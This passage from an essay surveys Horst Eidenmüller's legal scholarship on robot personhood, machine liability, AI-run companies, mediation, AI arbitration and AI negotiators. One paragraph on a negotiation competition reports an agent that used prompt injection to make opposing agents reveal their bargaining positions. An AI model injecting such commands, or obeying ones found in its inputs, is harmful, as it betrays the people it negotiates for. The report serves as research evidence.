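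Eidenmüller also argues that law expresses what people believe it means to be human, citing freedom of speech and disputes over abortion and same-sex marriage. He concludes that giving machines the power to own property and make contracts would dehumanise humans, even if the machines were smarter than people. In *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* ("Robots as Legal Subjects"), Forster and Rieder (2021) similarly concluded that giving robots legal personality would blur the boundary between humans and machines.

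The German lawyer Jan-Erik Schirmer shares this worry but draws a different conclusion. In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* (2019), he warns of a "humanization trap" in which lawmakers who make robots full legal persons must then justify every right they withhold, including worker protection and constitutional rights. He proposes partial legal capacity, which German law already gives to companies in the process of formation, so that they can sign the contracts they need to get started but cannot do everything a registered company can. Robots would get only the capacities they need as "sophisticated servants", and anyone who wanted to add a right would have to justify it. For example, a shopping program could make a purchase for its owner without owning anything itself.

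Eidenmüller had dismissed an earlier version of Schirmer's idea as uncritically utilitarian. But partial legal capacity addresses much of his worry about dehumanisation, because a program that can only buy things on somebody's behalf is hardly a rival to human beings. A better objection would be that the law does not need partial capacity. A vending machine sells drinks without legal capacity because the law attributes the sale to its operator, and Eidenmüller argued in the same lecture that existing legal categories, suitably refined, can deal with robots.

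European politics has moved closer to his view. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". Pizzetti (2025) reports in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the European Union now treats even the most advanced AI systems as products.

### How safe machines must be

In *Machine Performance and Human Failure* (2018), a post on the Oxford Law Blogs, Eidenmüller next asked when the law should allow autonomous machines at all. Under a simple cost-benefit analysis, driverless cars should be legal as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, and human driving should perhaps be illegal from then on. He thought this analysis left out things that are hard to measure, such as the joy of driving. He also argued that if humans differ in kind from machines, a society may reasonably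 require machines to be much safer than humans, because people have to live among other people but can choose whether to let machines onto their roads.

Delaying driverless cars until they meet a higher safety standard can lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 3,000 people a year in a country and driverless cars would kill 2,400. A government that waits until the cars are 90% safer accepts 600 extra deaths for every year it waits. Those victims have rights too, so an appeal to rights does not clearly favour waiting. Eidenmüller might answer that a state is more responsible for deaths caused by machines it has allowed on the road, but the state also licenses human drivers.

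Eidenmüller is more persuasive on the standard of care for humans. If courts measured people against machines, a driver with normal human reactions would be careless by definition, and almost everyone would have to give up driving. At some point even going for a walk could become too risky. He would therefore hold humans to a human standard. Under a fault rule for human drivers, a pedestrian could then get compensation if a machine hit her but nothing if a reasonably careful human did.

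He still favoured strict liability for machines, and thought that this choice did not depend on a society's philosophy. In medicine, he argued that where machines take over the crucial parts of diagnosis or treatment, their owners should be strictly liable. For cars he had placed liability on the maker, and he gave no reason for placing it on the owner here. A hospital would often own the diagnostic machine, and may know little about how it works.

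In the longer article, also titled *Machine Performance and Human Failure* (2019), he called his position a "humanistic approach". Under this approach, lawmakers may pursue total welfare, but only within limits set by human rights, some degree of fair distribution, and protection for human weakness. He held that these limits are stricter in some countries than in others.

### Consumers and the gains from AI

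Eidenmüller also addressed fair distribution in an article with Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law and law and economics at Humboldt University in Berlin. In *Down by Algorithms?*, Wagner and Eidenmüller (2019) examined firms that use data to tailor prices and offers to each consumer. Wagner (2018) wrote in a summary of the same title that such firms know at least as much about consumers as consumers know about themselves.

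One practice they discussed is personalised pricing. Suppose a shop would sell a coat for €60 or more and a customer would pay up to €100. At an ordinary price of €75, the customer gains €25 and the shop €15. If the shop knows her limit, it can charge €99, which leaves her €1 and the shop €39. The total gain is €40 in both cases, so the two prices are equally efficient. Personalised prices can even increase the total, because the shop can now sell a coat for €69 to someone who would not have bought it at €75. The objection to personalised pricing is about who gets the gain, which efficiency does not measure, as Eidenmüller had pointed out in his thesis.

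Wagner and Eidenmüller also dealt with firms that exploit consumers' errors of judgment and firms that shape what consumers want. Shaping wants causes more trouble for economic analysis, because economists normally take people's wants as given and assess how well a market satisfies them. If the seller has created the want, the buyer's willingness to pay is poor evidence that the purchase benefits her. Wagner and Eidenmüller considered remedies including cooling-off periods and disclosure duties.

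Eidenmüller and Wagner (2021), in *Law by Algorithm*, collected this article and several others, including the inaugural lecture, and added new chapters on a European Parliament proposal for AI liability and on digital dispute resolution. They repeatedly argued that algorithms can greatly increase total welfare while benefiting only a few, above all the largest technology companies. They considered antitrust law too blunt and slow, and wanted contract law and other private law to protect consumers and small businesses earlier. The introduction also blames human-centred law for neglecting animals and future generations, which is in tension with the lecture a few pages later, where Eidenmüller defends the human character of law against robots.

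### Companies without human directors

Defenders of legal personality for robots often point to companies, which own property and make contracts although they are not human. In 2017 Eidenmüller replied that companies always act "through" humans, because humans sit on their boards and take the final decisions. He added that this was true "at least for the time being".

In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Eidenmüller and John Armour, a professor of law and finance at Oxford, argued that competition would eventually force firms to replace human directors with algorithms, if the law allowed it and the algorithms performed better (Armour and Eidenmüller 2020). They did not think that the AI of the time could replace top executives, but they expected that subsidiaries with one narrow task could soon run themselves. Company law in the Cayman Islands does not require any director to be human. Delaware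 requires all directors to be human, but on one reading of its statute a company can do without a board.

Their example was a taxi firm that puts each driverless taxi into a separate company, with an algorithm to take orders and send bills. Suppose each company owns €30,000 and one taxi causes €500,000 of harm. The victims can get at most €30,000, and the parent firm loses no more than that. The managers of an ordinary company might be personally liable, which gives them a reason to be careful, but a company run by an algorithm has no such managers.

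Armour and Eidenmüller proposed strict liability for the company whenever its algorithm causes harm by acting unlawfully, with insurance as a condition of registration. Insurers would charge safer companies less. The founders would also have to keep the algorithm's goals within limits set by law, since a machine rigidly pursues even a badly chosen goal. As an alternative to insurance, they considered making shareholders pay for the harm in proportion to their holdings, but warned that owners could hide behind chains of foreign companies. They expected states to compete by offering lax rules, at least in the short run.

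This scheme keeps the lecture's combination of strict liability and insurance, but it makes the AI's user liable instead of its producer. Armour and Eidenmüller reasoned that the company decides how to specify and deploy its algorithms and so can prevent harm most cheaply. That is plausible for a bank that builds its own system, but a small firm that rents a general-purpose model can do much less about the model's faults. For such firms, the lecture's reasoning about car makers suggests that the supplier should be liable.

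Companies run by AI weaken the 2017 reply. If a company can own property and make contracts with no human on its board, it no longer acts through humans, and the difference between a company and a robot with legal personality becomes small. Eidenmüller could respond that such companies still act *for* humans, who own them and set their goals. But that is also true of a driverless taxi or of Schirmer's sophisticated servants, so it gives no reason to treat companies and robots differently.

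Eidenmüller and Wagner wrote in 2021 that they did not expect robots with legal personality "anytime soon". An AI that controlled a company could use the company's legal personality instead of having its own. A legislator who shared Eidenmüller's fear of dehumanisation could prevent this by requiring human directors, but Eidenmüller and Armour describe the traditional case for that requirement as weak.

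## Dispute resolution, from mediation to AI negotiators

Eidenmüller learned to mediate before he became a professor. On the law firm Hogan Lovells' podcast *HL Influencers* (2025), he recalled training as a mediator at Harvard and developing negotiation workshops with friends in the 1990s. He later directed a centre for negotiation and mediation at Münster and the Munich Center for Dispute Resolution.

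### Mediation and consumers' rights

Mediation suits businesses because they often want more from each other than a court can order. Suppose a supplier and a customer disagree over an invoice for €100,000. A judge can only decide how much the customer owes. With a mediator's help, the customer might pay €70,000 and place a new order that earns the supplier another €40,000.

Eidenmüller's first book on mediation (2000) covered the law on agreements to mediate, mediators' contracts, settlements and international cases. A book on mediation in business, which he wrote with Christian Duve and Andreas Hacke, reached its third edition in 2019. He co-wrote a book on managing negotiations in 2009 and edited a volume on mediation law with Gerhard Wagner in 2015. The Oxford Faculty of Law announced another co-authored book, on professional conflict management, in February 2025.

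He was more critical of out-of-court schemes for consumers, which the European Union promoted in 2013 with a directive and a regulation. In "Against False Settlement" (2014), he and Martin Engel argued that such schemes can weaken the rights they are supposed to enforce. They had already published a German article on the new rules, "Die Schlichtungsfalle" ("The Conciliation Trap").

Suppose a shop owes a customer a full refund of €400 for a broken washing machine. A conciliator suggests €250, and she accepts because a lawsuit would take months. The shop keeps €150 that it owes her. If it expects to settle every such claim for €250, it has less reason to sell machines that work. Eidenmüller's case for strict liability rests on the same point about incentives.

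Defenders of these schemes can reply that hardly anyone sues over €400, so a customer who turns down €250 often gets nothing. In a 2017 article, Eidenmüller called for online courts or arbitration for consumers. These would answer the objection if they were cheap enough to use, because a court that applies the law awards the full €400.

Courts also influence disputes that never reach them. If both sides think a claim for €100,000 has a 60% chance of success, they will probably settle for about €60,000. Lawyers call this bargaining "in the shadow of the law". In January 2024 Eidenmüller published *Expanding the Shadow of the Law*, a study of how courts should handle disputes between businesses in a digital world. He wrote it with Kathrin Eidenmüller, a judge at the Munich Court of Appeals, and Conor McLaughlin, a London barrister. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law, the study draws on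 24 structured interviews with senior legal practitioners. A sample of this size can show what experienced lawyers want from a court, but not how common their views are. It also provides little evidence about small businesses that cannot afford senior lawyers.

### Arbitration without a human arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties replace the judge with someone they have chosen. In *What is an Arbitration?* (2020), Eidenmüller and Faidon Varesis, then a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, asked whether the parties could choose a machine instead.

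Whether a machine's decision counts as an arbitral award matters because the New York Convention of 1958 lets the winner enforce an award in more than 170 jurisdictions. If the decision is not an award, the winner cannot rely on the Convention and may have to start again in an ordinary court.

In a summary for the Oxford Law Blogs, Eidenmüller and Varesis called the concept of arbitration "normatively loaded", meaning that it reflects what a jurisdiction's lawyers and lawmakers expect from the process. They found nothing in the concept that requires human control or even human input. Modern arbitration relied on human arbitrators because it developed in the twentieth century, when only humans could do the work. Eidenmüller and Varesis concluded that the law should permit arbitration run entirely by AI once it is technically feasible, and that the New York Convention could accommodate it.

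They expected states to compete for this business and thought this would be beneficial. Common law countries such as England would probably have an advantage, because their law relies heavily on past cases, which a machine can learn from. They advised other states to keep mandatory rules to a minimum and to publish arbitral awards. This repeats Eidenmüller's "law as a product" argument and has the weakness he pointed out in 2009, because a consumer who accepts an AI arbitrator in the small print of a phone contract is unlikely to know what she has agreed to.

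Existing law is less favourable to AI arbitration than the two authors suggested. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) concludes that American courts cannot enforce AI-generated awards under the Federal Arbitration Act as it stands. In *Robots replacing human arbitrators*, Walters compared the laws of eleven jurisdictions with a reputation for favouring arbitration and found that they do not clearly provide for a robot arbitrator. The New York Convention also lets a court refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy, so a state opposed to AI awards could block them without changing the treaty.

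The article is hard to reconcile with Eidenmüller's inaugural lecture, in which he said robots would never interpret contracts. Arbitrators spend much of their time doing that. He and Varesis avoided the difficulty by asking whether a machine can do the job, not whether it understands what it is doing. But if deciding a dispute over millions does not require understanding, it is not obvious why legal personality should require it.

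### How AI could change a negotiation

Negotiators usually do not know how far the other side will go. Each side has a best alternative to a deal, such as another supplier or a lawsuit, and will reject anything worse. These alternatives determine the bargaining range, which runs from the least a seller will accept to the most a buyer will pay. In *Game Over* (2024), Eidenmüller gives three reasons why the range is hard to see: people rarely know the other side's alternative, they do not know what else it wants, and both sides can gain by lying. Talks may therefore fail even when a deal would have benefited both sides. He also wrote a journal article on the subject, *The Advent of the AI Negotiator* (2025).

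He expects AI to make the range easier to see. Software can search public information for each side's alternatives, infer its interests from past behaviour and perhaps detect lies from facial movements. AI also makes talks cheaper and less emotional. If both sides can see the range, he argues, they should quickly agree on the middle. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who need to coordinate tend to choose a solution that stands out, which Schelling called a "focal point". An even split stands out, and it seems fair because neither side can make the deal alone.

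Suppose a seller will accept 100 or more for a machine and a buyer will pay up to 140, its full value to him. If they split the difference evenly, the price is 120 and each side gains 20.

Eidenmüller does not expect most negotiations to end this way. Large companies can spread the cost of specialised software over thousands of similar deals, and they have the data to train it. A buyer who knows the seller's limit and hides his own can offer 101 and keep almost the whole gain.

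Even if both sides know everything, the better-equipped side can shift the bargaining range in its favor. Suppose AI finds the buyer another seller who would accept 110. The buyer will no longer pay more than that, so the range shrinks to 100–110 and the even split falls to 105. The buyer's gain rises from 20 to 35, and the original seller's falls from 20 to 5.

This example is fair, because a second offer at 110 is ordinary competition. A seller with similar software might find another customer at 135, and then both sides would do better elsewhere. The worry is more serious when a powerful company worsens the other side's alternative. If the seller's limit of 100 is an offer from a rival customer, and the buyer persuades that customer to withdraw, the seller might have to accept as little as 80. The even split then falls from 120 to 110, although the buyer has not found a cheaper machine.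 Eidenmüller compares the weaker side's position to a chess endgame in which every available move loses.

His main example is the retailer Walmart, which in 2022 began using a chatbot from the firm Pactum to renegotiate 89 of its more than 100,000 supplier contracts. Suppliers could offer Walmart discounts or more time to pay. In return, Walmart would give them 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract, instead of being able to end it immediately. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers who took part. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

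Eidenmüller argues that suppliers were merely choosing from options that Walmart had set. But the results do not look much like a decisive win for Walmart. More than a third of the suppliers did not agree, the savings were small, and those who did agree got more security in return. Walmart also had bargaining power because of its size long before it used a chatbot.

### Testing the forecast

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 250 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other in more than 180,000 negotiations. Some negotiations covered only price, and others covered several issues, such as the terms of a lease or a job. Every agent used the same small OpenAI model, so differences in their results came from the instructions.

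Agents instructed to be friendly reached more deals but got less per deal, while dominant agents got more. In negotiations over several issues, the friendly agents still earned more overall because they reached agreement more often.

One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, slipping its opponents a command to reveal their bargaining positions. Its opponents gave it some of the lowest ratings in the competition. The agent that earned the most in negotiations over several issues prepared thoroughly. It worked out its goals, its limits and its opponent's likely priorities, and kept this reasoning hidden. Its opponents gave it the second-highest rating.

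These results support Eidenmüller's view that negotiation is largely about information. They count against his remark that machines do not make mistakes, since few human buyers would reveal their limit just because the seller told them to. They also suggest that a good agent need not be expensive, because the best agents differed from the rest only in their instructions.

However, the competition could not test his main prediction. No participant had a better model than the others, and no agent depended on another as a small supplier may depend on Walmart. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, so a bad reputation had no later consequences.

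In a Stanford-led study of unequal AI agents, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *AI agents could give everyone a lawyer, an accountant and a negotiator* (2026). That is a real disadvantage, but much smaller than the nearly total loss Eidenmüller fears.

The podcast *AI meets Negotiation Expertise* reports larger figures from simulations with 120 experienced negotiators. When only one side had AI support, that side gained over 40% more than the other. When both sides used AI well, their joint gains rose by 84%. These results fit both parts of Eidenmüller's argument, but they deserve some caution because the podcast is reporting its makers' own research.

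AI can also mislead the people it advises, which is a separate problem for his forecast of quick settlements. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that clients who use AI have unrealistic expectations and cite inaccurate or irrelevant cases. If the claimant's AI values a claim at 150 and the defendant's values it at 90, the two sides may see no bargaining range. The lawyers are not neutral, since they also complain that these clients second-guess them, but this obstacle is plausible.

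PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts at scale and that companies must decide how much authority to give them. Eidenmüller has continued to work on the subject, and in October 2026 the Oxford Faculty of Law reported on his views about the future of AI in contract negotiation.

In the Hogan Lovells podcast, he rejected the European Union's AI Act as a remedy because he thought it would ban some useful applications, miss some harmful ones and drive investment elsewhere. He preferred competitive markets, wide access to AI tools and, if necessary, tough antitrust measures against the largest technology companies. He thus gave antitrust law a larger role than he and Wagner had in 2021. Competition is probably the most important of these remedies, because free AI tools would help a supplier prepare but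 would not give it another customer as large as Walmart.

### Should AI companies pay universities?

In December 2025 Eidenmüller applied the same reasoning to his employer. Oxford gives all its students and staff access to ChatGPT Edu, the university version of OpenAI's chatbot. In *Wrong Way Round*, a post on the *Oxford Business Law Blog*, he argued that OpenAI should be paying Oxford. He disclosed that he had used ChatGPT Edu for his research.

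Eidenmüller estimated that about 31,700 of Oxford's 43,000 students and staff would become active users of OpenAI's tool. If it is worth $120 to $240 a year to each of them, the university gains about $4–8 million a year. OpenAI gains a famous customer whose example may persuade other universities and governments to sign up. Eidenmüller thought this could bring OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in extra profit over several years, and that even a small share of that would probably exceed Oxford's annual benefit. He argued that because neither side can make the deal alone, they should split the total gain equally, which would mean OpenAI paying Oxford.

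He stressed that these were estimates, because the contracts are confidential. But the comparison is also uneven, because it covers several years of OpenAI's profit and only one year of Oxford's benefit. Suppose the extra profit is $50 million over five years and a fifth of it, or $2 million a year, is due to Oxford's example. If Oxford gains $6 million a year before any fee, an even split leaves each side with $4 million a year, so Oxford should pay OpenAI $2 million a year.

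Eidenmüller's case for a better deal is stronger. Oxford could switch to another supplier, run open models on its own computers, limit its use of ChatGPT or leave publicly and damage OpenAI's reputation. He calls competition between suppliers "cutthroat". Yet if Oxford's name is worth so much, one of OpenAI's rivals should already have offered to pay for it. He could answer that universities signed in a hurry and never asked, but that would explain the first contracts better than any renewals.

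A harder objection to answer is that payment would destroy much of what OpenAI was paying for. Oxford's choice reassures other universities because they assume Oxford chose the tool on its merits. If they learned that OpenAI had paid, they would have good reason to discount Oxford's choice. Eidenmüller points out that companies pay to put their names on business schools and stadiums, but people don't treat a stadium's name as an expert's verdict on the sponsor's products.

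### Voting on a blockchain

Eidenmüller returned to arbitration in a June 2026 paper with Anna-Sophie Hochgürtel, a doctoral student at Oxford. *Guessing Is Not Judging* examines systems that settle disputes by a vote among strangers on a blockchain, a shared digital record that no single party controls. On Kleros, one such system, jurors stake digital tokens and vote for one side. Those who vote with the majority receive a reward, and the others lose part of their stake. The prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on events such as elections, sends disputed bets to a similar system called UMA.

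Both systems rely on Schelling's focal points. Their operators claim that the honest answer stands out, so a juror who wants to match the majority will vote for it. Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller reply that a dispute with an obvious answer would usually have settled already. Even where one answer stands out, it may be a common prejudice or mistake. A juror who thinks the claimant is right but expects most others to disagree earns money by voting against the claimant.

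Their point about settlement applies better to Kleros than to Polymarket. Two businesses can settle an obvious case, but thousands of people on opposite sides of a bet can hardly negotiate with one another, so some of Polymarket's disputes may have clear answers.

The two authors also argue that these votes would not be arbitral awards even if they were always correct. An arbitrator looks for the best-justified answer and gives reasons for it, while a juror on Kleros predicts what other jurors will do. A result that is not an award would not benefit from the New York Convention.

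The winner of a dispute may not need the New York Convention if the disputed money is already in a smart contract, a program that pays out automatically. Lehmann notes in *The New York Convention's Borderline* that such "self-enforcement" could make the legal question moot. Eidenmüller and Wagner suggested in 2021 that states might, as a last resort, take control of parts of private blockchain transactions through the digital infrastructure.

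The 2026 argument also sets a higher standard for AI arbitrators than Eidenmüller and Varesis did in 2020, when they asked only whether a machine could perform an arbitrator's functions. A program trained to predict how past tribunals would have decided a case guesses much as a Kleros juror does. An AI that weighs the arguments and explains its decision might meet the new standard, but a court would then have to determine whether the stated reasons had actually led to the decision.
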